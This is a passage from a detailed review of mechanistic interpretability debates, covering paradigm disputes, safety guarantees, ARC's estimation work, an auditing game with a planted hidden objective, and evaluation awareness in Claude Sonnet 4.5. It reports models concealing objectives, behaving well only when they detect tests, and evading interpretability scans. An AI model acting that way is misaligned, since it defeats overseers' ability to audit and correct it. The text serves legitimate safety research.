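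In a comment on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, the researcher Adam Shai agreed that computational neuroscience lacks the right framework. He saw some weak evidence for this in interpretability, where the same ideas have not led to much progress even though experiments are easy to run. He also questioned whether parameter decomposition was a new paradigm, and rewrote part of Sharkey's case for it with "activation" in place of "parameter" to show how little of the argument had to change.

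Shai asked what a typical researcher should do differently if the field has a poor paradigm instead of none. Sharkey replied that he wasn't sure the distinction made much difference to what researchers should do. He thought that knowing more neuroscience might have saved the field some time, but not a huge amount, and that interpretability has since largely overtaken computational neuroscience as a source of relevant ideas.

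The commenter TsviBT was willing to give up "pre-paradigmatic" but wanted another word for a field with no satisfactory paradigm for the parts that really matter. Someone suggested saying that the field "lacks good paradigms". TsviBT still wanted an adjective, arguing that such fields share features that affect how people should approach research in them, and that people coordinate more easily around a named category.

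In the most serious complaint, one commenter asked why Sharkey's history ignored work on explainable AI by researchers outside the field's own community. The commenter believed that Olah had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his research from methods with known weaknesses, and that mechanistic methods had then repeatedly failed in the same ways.

### The word "mechanistic" and two communities

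*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) had already documented much of that history. When Olah first used the phrase in public, in 2020, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's output. Researchers were growing sceptical of these maps, and Olah has confirmed that he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from them. The approach was new for image models, but when his group turned to language models in 2021, other researchers had been analysing them for about five years with probes, attention patterns and studies of single neurons. Those researchers had run their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018.

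Many of the people who followed Olah's group into studying language models were new to language research, or to machine learning, and joined because they worried about the risks of advanced AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some argued against publishing it in case it sped up dangerous AI. Established language researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods. For example, a popular guide by Neel Nanda credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. The guide also described the technique as mechanistic, but not the paper it credited.

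Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current uses of "mechanistic". It can refer to research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, to any research on a network's internals, to whatever the community around Olah's work produces, or to interpretability in general. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tries to restore a technical meaning by requiring, among other things, that an explanation be falsifiable and trace the whole process. But Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that requiring a complete causal path from input to output would exclude most of the field's early work, including the discovery of induction heads, which are only one step in such a path.

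The split probably harmed the research. By 2019 language researchers knew that, without careful controls, many probes seemed to extract more information from random word vectors than from trained ones. They responded by improving baselines and limiting probe complexity. Six years later, other researchers had to show that automated labelling scores for sparse autoencoders have a similar flaw. Anthropic's researchers had compared their first autoencoders with a random network in 2023, but such comparisons had not become standard practice. The complaint about Sharkey's omissions is therefore fair, and it matters more than whether neuroscience deserves the credit.

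### Model solutions, puzzles and standards

According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Kuhn's deepest sense of "paradigm" was the exemplar, a concrete solution from which students learn to extend a field. Interpretability has several candidate exemplars. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has been a standard test case since 2022, and Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how Anthropic's first results with sparse autoencoders prompted a flurry of follow-up work.

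Researchers cannot fully rely on these solutions the way physicists could rely on Newton's account of the planets while working on harder cases. In GPT-2 small, a circuit half the size of the published one matches the model's performance better. One of Olah's coauthors now thinks the two of them misread the car circuit, their original example of superposition.

The field's researchers share many problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common list, with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several smaller organisations and a number of universities. But a problem is a puzzle in Kuhn's sense only if the paradigm supplies the means to solve it, so that a failure counts against the researcher and not the theory. Shrinkage in sparse autoencoders was such a puzzle. Researchers agreed on what was wrong, and several groups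 fixed it without questioning the method. How to divide a network into parts is a different kind of problem, because a paradigm would normally settle it before detailed work began. When DeepMind's sparse autoencoder latents did worse than a linear probe, the team doubted the method.

Researchers agree least on the standards for judging interpretability work. In 2020 Olah and colleagues described deep-learning researchers who wanted a benchmark for interpretability methods, and researchers in human–computer interaction who wanted to test explanations on users. Olah and colleagues instead proposed making falsifiable claims about particular networks. The disagreement has since continued in a different form. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes mechanistic interpretability as a form of scientific realism, in which researchers look for the one true algorithm that a network runs.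 People who doubt that this is feasible prefer to judge an explanation by how useful it is for some task. An explanation could easily meet one of these standards and fail the other.

By Kuhn's criteria, the field is well ahead of the study of electricity before Franklin. It still falls short of normal science, mainly because its researchers have no agreed way to decide when an explanation is right.

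### One correct way to divide a network

Some apparent failures may come from the unexamined assumption that every network has a single correct division into parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and whole organisms without treating one level as the real one, and the level that matters most depends on what they want to know. On this view, latent splitting need not be an anomaly. A dictionary with one latent for "bank" and a larger one with several may both be right, at different levels of detail.

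This is a good answer to feature splitting but a much weaker one to absorption. A latent for words starting with S that misses "short" will mislead anyone who uses it to find all such words, whatever level of detail they prefer.

Williams and colleagues also attribute some of the confusion over "feature" to the word's two meanings. It can refer to something inside the model, such as a direction, or to what that thing represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers have long distinguished the two, calling the first the vehicle and the second the content. Researchers who use one word for both can easily misunderstand each other, because what a model represents is a different question from where and in what form it does so.

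Their best evidence that such distinctions help is a series of studies on introspection. Early studies measured only whether language models described themselves accurately, which a model could do by drawing on general knowledge about systems like itself. The philosopher Robert Long suggested ways to control for this, then worked with interpretability researchers on a stricter test, which a model passes if it predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs can. Anthropic later drew on this work for its own experiments. Two other researchers then argued that those experiments showed that a model had noticed interference with its internal state, but not that it had direct access to the content of the interference.

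Many philosophers define deception as intentionally causing a false belief. A model that writes fiction or makes an honest mistake produces falsehoods without deceiving anyone, so a probe that detects false statements does not necessarily detect deception.

### What is verbal and what affects research

Much of the dispute is about what "paradigm" means. Bereska and Gavves call mechanistic interpretability pre-paradigmatic in the same review that lists it as one of four interpretability "paradigms". In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) divide interpretability into two paradigms, building models to be explainable and explaining them after training, which they regard as incompatible. Barez and colleagues include both in a list of three and call them complementary. Sharkey is right that the field has a paradigm if the word means a general approach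 with its own concepts and methods, but his critics are right if it means an accepted achievement that researchers use to decide what to look for and whether they have found it. Neither side disputes that "feature" lacks a satisfactory definition or that sparse autoencoders have serious problems.

Whether the field has a paradigm affects how researchers should treat evidence. Olah and Jermyn argue that experimenters in a mature field know which few hypotheses are plausible, so they can use a single well-chosen number to decide between them. A physicist in the 1800s could not have explained the Sun's energy this way, because the plausible hypotheses would not have included nuclear physics. If interpretability is in the same position, a precise measurement of the wrong quantity is of little use, and researchers should first search detailed data for patterns too complex to be accidental.

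Even then they need controls, as Olah and Jermyn recognise. A saliency map can look convincing only because it reproduces the outlines of the photograph. Psychologists responded to their own false positives by registering hypotheses in advance and correcting for the number of tests, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that interpretability researchers build similar safeguards. These safeguards help most once researchers have a definite hypothesis to test, so the two recommendations suit different stages of the same project.

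The lack of agreement matters most for safety claims that something, such as a hidden goal, is absent from a model, because an auditor must decide what counts as a part before listing all of the model's parts. If the right division into parts depends on the purpose, as Williams and colleagues suggest, the auditor must also show that a hidden goal would be visible in the chosen division.

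## The argument over safety guarantees, 2023 to 2026

Many safety researchers took up mechanistic interpretability because they hoped to show eventually that a model will never do certain things. Olah's 2023 note on the field's long-term aims gave the examples "a model will never lie" and "a model will never manipulate us". Machine learning researchers normally measure average performance on inputs like the ones in training, whereas "never" covers the worst case on any input. Olah thought the task might be slightly easier if only deliberate failures mattered, but he did not know how to define them.

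In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a weaker but more definite goal. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he hoped for a check-up, like a brain scan, with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power and the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Anthropic's target was that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei was more cautious in his own forecast, saying he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so he described a race between interpretability and the models' intelligence.

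Amodei argued that behavioural tests are least reliable for detecting deception, because they depend on the behaviour that a deceptive model would fake. He compared such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be informative but is obviously unreliable. As evidence of progress, he cited an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

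In Amodei's comparison, a doctor scans a patient, treats the disease and scans again. This works in medicine because a tumour doesn't change in response to the scanner. If a developer keeps retraining a model until its scan looks clean, the process favours any change that produces a clean scan, including one that moves the problem to where the scan can't detect it. The second scan is good evidence only if the developer has not trained the model, directly or indirectly, to pass it.

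### Whether other methods would do better

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed a list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risks of AI and rejected most of them. He argued that whatever people want to achieve with interpretability, they could probably achieve better by other means. For example, one item on the list was predicting sudden gains in ability, such as the gain from induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated phrase. Segerie replied that researchers can detect this gain by measuring a model's loss during training and asking it to copy random tokens, and that interpretability only explained the gain afterwards.

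He expected the same of deception. He thought that if DeepMind announced it had found deception in a language model, it would probably have done so with ordinary prompts. He recommended adversarial testing, checks for inconsistent answers, experiments on models trained to deceive, and monitoring of the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A model near human level would probably need to write out its reasoning to plan anything catastrophic, and people can read text much more easily than activations.

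These alternatives also have weaknesses. A model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produces its answer, and future models may do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read. DeepMind's later experiment on harmful requests supports only part of Segerie's claim, because the linear probe that beat sparse autoencoders is also a white-box method.

Segerie's objection to listing a model's features is harder to answer, because it would apply even if the tools were perfect. A feature is not dangerous in itself, since one that represents guns might help a model design a weapon or recognise one in a photograph. A model could also be disposed to deceive people without having any deceptive thoughts for an auditor to find. Segerie quotes the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who compared such a model to a factory cleaning robot that has no plans for a jungle because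 it has never been in one. The model might behave well under supervision as a general policy and work out how to seize power only when it got the chance.

Defenders can reply that the claim would rest on circuits as well as features. An auditor who understood how a model chooses its actions might find that the choice depends on whether anyone is watching, even if the model had no plan yet. Segerie considers this the same strategy in other terms. It improves on a list of features, but it requires the auditor to predict what a mechanism would do in situations that have never arisen. Some of those situations involve things outside the network. In one of Segerie's examples, a model follows instructions from a book, so its actions depend on the book's contents.

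One commenter objected to Segerie's whole way of arguing, saying that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical benefits, and that designing safe networks requires understanding what happens inside them. Segerie answered that this defence would justify any research at all, so people still have to compare specific proposals. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts responds to a related view, that at this early stage collecting evidence by trial and error is more efficient than developing deeper theories. He calls this a "wait and see" position and suggests that people who hold it should hope someone else is willing to take the risk of developing those theories. This is a good argument for having some interpretability research, but it doesn't settle how much,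 and Segerie's complaint was partly that too many junior researchers chose it.

In a later review of his post, Segerie wrote that some of his claims were incorrect. Sparse autoencoders and methods for steering models had made him more optimistic that interpretability was feasible. He also thought he had probably been wrong to fear that useful findings would be too dangerous to publish. But he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that did better than older methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. Audits in 2025 and 2026 tested more directly whether mechanistic techniques can do this.

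### Whether a short explanation is possible

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a more general case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers. They argue that a modern AI model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour comes from many weak interactions between its parts. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

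The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person could keep in mind would have to fit in about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would be at least a billion times smaller than the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if such an explanation could account for the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that worked as well. A summary of the main patterns may be possible, but it would leave out the rare cases that don't follow simple rules, which are often the dangerous ones.

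Requiring an explanation to fit in a paragraph is unreasonably strict. Engineers understand processors that none of them could describe from memory, because they can divide the work and look things up. An explanation a thousandth the size of a terabyte would still be a gigabyte, or about 170 million words of English. Nobody could read it all, but software could search it for the parts relevant to a particular question. People would then depend on other AI systems to write and search the explanation, however, which brings back Olah's worry about trusting the explainer.

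Researchers can also answer many questions with much less than a full explanation. To find out why a model refused one request, a researcher can ignore whatever had no effect on that refusal. This helps with claims about single cases, but to claim that a model will never lie again, a researcher has to consider everything.

The comparison with weather supports Hendrycks and Hiscott less than it first appears to. Olah pointed out in 2023 that a theory of small parts can predict where a theory of the whole will fail. The ideal gas law describes a gas well without mentioning individual molecules, but it fails when the gas condenses into a liquid, and physicists need a theory of the molecules to predict when that will happen. If AI becomes dangerous in rare exceptions, a purely high-level theory may miss them too.

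Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In a 2021 study of BERT, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron, but the pattern disappeared in sentences from a different dataset. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task. The components the team identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Both cases are fair evidence that explanations often cover fewer inputs than they seem to. Another of their examples, saliency maps, is weaker evidence because mechanistic interpretability began partly as an alternative to them.

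Some researchers would rather start with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. They look for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then monitor it or change it. One argument for this approach is that models often behave much the same after whole layers are removed, which suggests that the overall organisation matters more than any single part.

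Olah had warned that searches of this kind tend to find whatever the researcher expects. Suppose a layer in an image classifier has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, but none for dogs' heads. A probe trained to find dogs' heads will succeed by combining the three, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the layer represents dogs' heads. This risk is a good reason to distrust high-level explanations, but it matters less if the aim is only to detect or control something. Representation engineering is also a white-box method, and Hendrycks and Hiscott agree that an "MRI for AI" would be useful. They note that a real MRI shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

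### What a clean result is worth

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to build highly reliable safeguards for very advanced AI. In May 2025 he argued that no current line of research would produce such safeguards, where "highly reliable" meant roughly a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He first presented his argument as a reply to Amodei, but later corrected this because Amodei had not explicitly claimed that interpretability was the only path.

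Nanda thought the main difficulty was proving a negative. Researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it, and he didn't know whether they would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to be confident. Their tools make errors, and they have no independent record of what the model is doing to check the results against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of special rules and partly learned patterns alongside their tidier mechanisms. Nanda guessed that deception would be among the tidier mechanisms, but he wasn't sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that researchers couldn't interpret them with these tools.

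Auditors who have tested their search only on planted goals can easily become overconfident. Suppose they examine 1,000 models, 100 of which have a hidden goal, and their search wrongly flags 5% of the other 900. In testing, the search found 80% of the planted goals, but it might find only 30% of goals that arise on their own.

| | If the search finds 80% | If the search finds 30% |
|---|---|---|
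| Models with a hidden goal that it flags | 80 | 30 |
| Models with a hidden goal that it clears | 20 | 70 |
| Models without one that it flags | 45 | 45 |
| Models without one that it clears | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a cleared model has a hidden goal | 20/875, or 2.3% | 70/925, or 7.6% |
| Chance that a flagged model has a hidden goal | 80/125, or 64% | 30/75, or 40% |

If the true detection rate is 30%, the auditors will report a 2.3% chance that the search missed a goal in a cleared model, when the real figure is 7.6%. They can't discover this error from the search results unless they have another way to find the missed goals.

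A search is more informative when it flags a model. A flag from even the poorer search raises the estimated probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 40%, and investigators can then look for confirmation by other means. Nanda was therefore more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't.

Meeting Anthropic's target of detecting "most" problems would not by itself do much to support claims that a model has no hidden goals. With a detection rate just above half, a cleared model would still have about a 5% chance of having a hidden goal. Lowering that chance to 0.1% would require a search that finds just over 99% of hidden goals. To be 95% confident of that rate, auditors would have to find about 350 planted goals without missing one.

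Models can often tell when they are being tested and may then pretend to obey, so Nanda did not argue for relying on behaviour alone. But he thought that people who rejected black-box methods because of such flaws were holding them to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. He expected black-box testing to improve through methods that are impossible with human suspects, such as questioning many copies of a model separately or editing its written reasoning so that it believes it has already ruled out a test.

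He therefore recommended using several imperfect methods together. Probes use little enough compute to run on every conversation, and they can pass suspicious ones to a monitor that uses more. Steering might make a model believe that it isn't in a test. Researchers puzzled by a model's behaviour could use interpretability to find possible explanations, then check them in other ways.

A second method adds little if it misses the same cases as the first. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden goal, and that a behavioural test finds 80% of these goals and an interpretability search finds 30%, each with 5% false alarms. If the two methods' failures are unrelated, a model that passes both has a 1.7% chance of a hidden goal, compared with 2.3% after the behavioural test alone. If the search finds only goals that the test also finds, the chance after passing both is about 2.4%, so the search adds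 nothing. Nanda's case for combining methods rests on the hope that internal and behavioural checks fail for different reasons, and auditors would have to measure whether they do.

One reply to Nanda is that a white-box method could, at least in principle, distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one that gives the same answers, which no black-box test can do. This is a good reason to keep studying models' internals, but it doesn't make today's tools more reliable. Nanda acknowledged that AI systems doing research on a huge scale might find methods that human researchers would not.

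### Partial coverage

An incomplete search would be less of a problem if auditors knew how incomplete it was. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the researchers had found about 3% of the concepts. But the count seems to refer to the largest dictionary, in which most latents were dead. The number in regular use was closer to 12 million, or about 1% of a billion, and all came from a single point in the model.

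These percentages don't translate directly into detection rates. Since dictionaries favour common concepts, a search could cover 1% of a model's concepts and still include deception, which appears in many stories. The relevant figure is the share of dangerous mechanisms the search would reveal, which nobody can calculate from the number of latents.

The share of a model's performance that an explanation recovers is a better measure, but it is still not sufficient. Suppose a model lies only when its input contains a particular sign that supervision has ended, which happens in one conversation in a million. An explanation that ignored this behaviour could predict every other conversation perfectly and get an excellent average score, but it would miss the lie, which is the behaviour that matters for safety.

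If researchers could explain 99.9% of a model, they could get around the problem by building a new model from the explained part and discarding the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Nanda doubted that this would be safe even if it were possible. The exact strengths of the latents might carry information that isn't in their labels, and many harmless-looking rules might combine to produce something harmful. Building such a model is also far from possible at present, as the poor match between Anthropic's replacement model and the original showed.

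### Proofs of a network's accuracy

A guarantee in the strict sense is a proof that covers every permitted input. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proposed using mechanistic explanations to make such proofs short enough to be practical. They tested the idea on small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short sequence.

The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible sequence. If there are 64 possible numbers, four positions give about 17 million sequences, which a computer can manage. Ten positions give more than a billion billion. An explanation can shorten the proof by covering many sequences at once. Suppose the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof then has to show that a larger number always gets more attention than a smaller one, by a wide enough margin, and that the copying works. Comparing every number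 with every other takes only 64 × 64 = 4,096 checks, however long the sequence is.

Proofs about a network's accuracy give researchers a way to measure how well they understand it. A vague explanation leaves many cases to check, and an unfaithful one leaves a large gap between the guaranteed accuracy and the actual accuracy. Gross and colleagues found that their shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. The later proofs for networks that combine rearrangements of five cards followed the same approach.

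The main obstacle to a proof is the part of the network that follows no obvious pattern. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects on the score of the right answer, each between −0.1 and 0.1. A proof has to allow for the possibility that together they lower the score by 10. If their directions are unrelated, they will typically change it by about 1 or less. So if the right answer leads by 5 without these effects, the network will almost certainly be correct, but the proof can't guarantee it. In a deep network, this uncertainty accumulates from layer to layer, and the guarantee soon becomes useless.

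### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI safety theory, accepts less than a proof. Its researchers assume that small effects like these are unrelated unless they have found structure that connects them. The resulting estimate could be wrong, but it doesn't have to allow for every conceivable coincidence.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, defines an explanation of a trained network as a "mechanistic estimate" of how well the network performs. A researcher makes this estimate by reasoning from the network's weights about what it will do. Sampling estimates performance from the results of some trials, on the assumption that the remaining cases resemble them. That assumption is risky if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. ARC's researchers try never to make it about the model or any of its parts.

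One of the two ways they judge an estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computing. *Competing with sampling* describes how ARC reorganised its research in 2025 around the goal of matching or beating sampling. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable hints about the network's structure. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. Adopting it would give researchers a numerical test of whether an explanation is good enough.

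The other, stricter way measures surprise in bits. A fact with a one-in-two chance of being true counts as one bit, and a one-in-2,048 coincidence counts as 11. The researcher adds up the bits for every fact that the explanation takes from the weights, plus any surprise that remains when the researcher learns the real accuracy. ARC counts a network as fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

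### A network with ten parameters

AlgZoo is a collection of small networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. One family reads a list of numbers and has to give the position of the second largest. The smallest network in that family reads only two numbers, so it has to give the position of the smaller one. It has two neurons, whose values it updates after reading each number.

ARC shows how to set the weights by hand so that the network is always right. After reading x₀, the first neuron holds ReLU(x₀) and the second holds ReLU(−x₀). After reading x₁, they hold

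h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₀)

h₂ = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

The score for position 0 is h₁ − h₂, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the score for position 1 is the negative of that. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons output 2 and 0 and the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly chooses the 3.

The trained network does nearly the same thing. When x₀ and x₁ are close, it compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes only when x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. Geometry gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate that precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands of trials, while the calculation takes a few steps.

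The explanation takes about 40 bits. Of these, 14 give the signs of the ten weights and whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1. Another 4 come from checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four regions of the input. The remaining 22 come from two regions where a₀ and a₁ agree to one part in 2,048. Training probably needed about 22 bits of optimization to make them agree, so ARC considers this network fully understood.

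The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers estimated its accuracy about as efficiently as sampling does, and they think they more or less understand the network.

They have not managed this for a network with 432 parameters, which picks out the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One stores the largest number up to the previous step, and another computes how much the newest number exceeds it. Others compute the largest number with one position left out. In the list 4, 9, 7, leaving out the 9 gives 7, the second-largest number, while leaving out either of the others gives 9. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

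ARC doesn't consider these findings a success, although many interpretability papers would present them as one. ARC's reason is that they don't yield a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. The researchers could not simplify the dense connections of most of the other 11 neurons. The handmade network uses 22 neurons instead of 16, and nobody has matched most of its neurons to neurons in the trained network. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

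The networks in AlgZoo are roughly a billion times smaller than a large language model, so this is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to understand a large language model completely. It is weaker evidence against more limited claims. A researcher could know exactly how the 432-parameter network tracks the largest number, and predict the effect of disabling that part, without being able to calculate how often the whole network is right.

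### Where the estimates stand

ARC's best result so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied networks made only of MLP layers, with random weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution. They wanted to estimate the average output of one such network from its weights.

A single neuron's average output can be calculated with a formula. If the neuron has weights 3 and 4 and its two inputs are independent standard normal variables, their weighted sum is normal with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5. Applying ReLU to this sum gives an average output of 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating that average by sampling would take roughly 9,500 trials to get a typical error of 0.03.

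After the first layer, the activations are no longer exactly normally distributed, but in a wide random network the sums entering each neuron stay approximately normal. The researchers therefore describe each layer with quantities called cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from normal. Their algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's. Keeping more cumulants makes the answer more accurate but takes more computation.

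For a network of width n and a typical error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so ignoring constant factors, it could in theory be about 256 times faster for a network 256 neurons wide. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough ε and polynomial activation functions. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the algorithms outperformed sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage was larger for rarer events, which matters for safety because a catastrophic failure might never appear in a sample.

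ARC has also started a public contest with AIcrowd to improve on these algorithms. But random networks are the easy case, since their weights have no learned structure that could violate the assumption that small effects are unrelated. A trained network works because its weights are related in ways that would be very unlikely by chance.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, describes how ARC hopes to get from random networks to safe AI. Its researchers would monitor a model's training to detect structure as it forms, then use that structure to correct their estimates. They would estimate the probability that the model causes a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. Several parts of this plan are missing. ARC doesn't fully understand any nontrivial example of using learned structure to improve an estimate. It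 has spent little time on real-world inputs, which, unlike normally distributed variables, don't follow a known formula. It also needs a mathematical definition of a catastrophe, or at least of good behaviour, before it can estimate how often a model will fail.

Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of the finished code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, an outside auditor who received only the finished model could learn nothing useful from them, which is why ARC wants to watch training. Ordinary training may never produce anything so opaque, but a guarantee that covers the worst case would have to deal with the possibility.

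In 2026 Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC, and in *Returning to ARC* he described its programme as two bets. The first is that every surprising regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, and he gives this less than even odds. At present, he writes, people have to run GPT-5.6 and count to find out how often it will solve a simple class of mathematical problems, because nobody can predict this by analysing how the model works.

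Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI surpasses human researchers in general. He still considers the work worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he knows of no better backup. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

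## Interpretability in audits, monitoring and incident investigations, 2025 to 2026

ARC's estimates do not yet work for trained language models, but AI companies still have to decide whether their models are safe to release. In 2025, Anthropic began using interpretability methods in some of its safety evaluations. Researchers also began to measure how much these methods help an investigator who can already question the model.

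### A hidden objective and four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the auditing game that Amodei cited in April 2025, in which teams searched a model for a planted flaw. The flaw was an objective to exploit known errors in the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired this objective. The trainers first gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The trainers then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing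 so. To win, investigators had to notice the model's odd behaviour and find the reason for it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams succeeded. Those three could examine the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages.

This difference in access makes the result hard to interpret, because the training data contained documents about the invented paper. Bricken and other researchers later gave the same task to AI agents with a sparse autoencoder. The agents succeeded when the autoencoder was trained on the same data as the model, and failed when those documents were left out of the autoencoder's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that the autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating text. The game shows that auditors with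 extensive access can find one planted objective. But one model isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, and a commercial model's training data is unlikely to include a paper explaining the model's objective.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Auditors of a commercial model don't know whether there is anything to find, and the model may recognise their tests. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that this recognition partly explained the low rates of deception it measured.

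Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, was the company's first to use methods from mechanistic interpretability. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes the main experiment. Features that seemed to represent that the scenario was artificial were active while the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these features by steering, the model wrote less often that it was in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more. When they subtracted an evaluation-awareness direction from its activations, the measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%. Even then, the model was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

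The experiment is good evidence that something along this direction helped keep the model's behaviour good during the tests. That is a causal claim about particular scenarios, and an intervention is the right kind of evidence for it. Anthropic therefore could not take the 0% at face value.

The 8% is much weaker evidence about how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The scenarios were deliberately extreme, and Anthropic did not release the steered model. The figure also depends on how much of the direction the researchers subtracted, since subtracting too little may leave some awareness in place and subtracting too much may disturb other computations. A comparison with random directions can rule out general disturbance, but it can't show whether the direction also represents something else. For example, a direction that represents "something is wrong here" might help a model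 refuse to commit blackmail whether or not anyone is testing it.

### Activation oracles

Steering also requires researchers to know in advance what they are looking for. Several newer tools translate activations into text, so an auditor can read them without first choosing a concept.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle begins as a copy of the model it will study. The researchers write a question containing a placeholder, such as "? Is this a positive sentiment?", and insert an activation v from the studied model at the question mark. After the second layer, the oracle's own activation h at that position becomes

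h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where the added term has the direction of v and the length of h. Activations from different layers therefore arrive at a similar strength.

The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about a hidden instruction, such as one telling the assistant to talk like a pirate. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only ten hours on one high-end processor.

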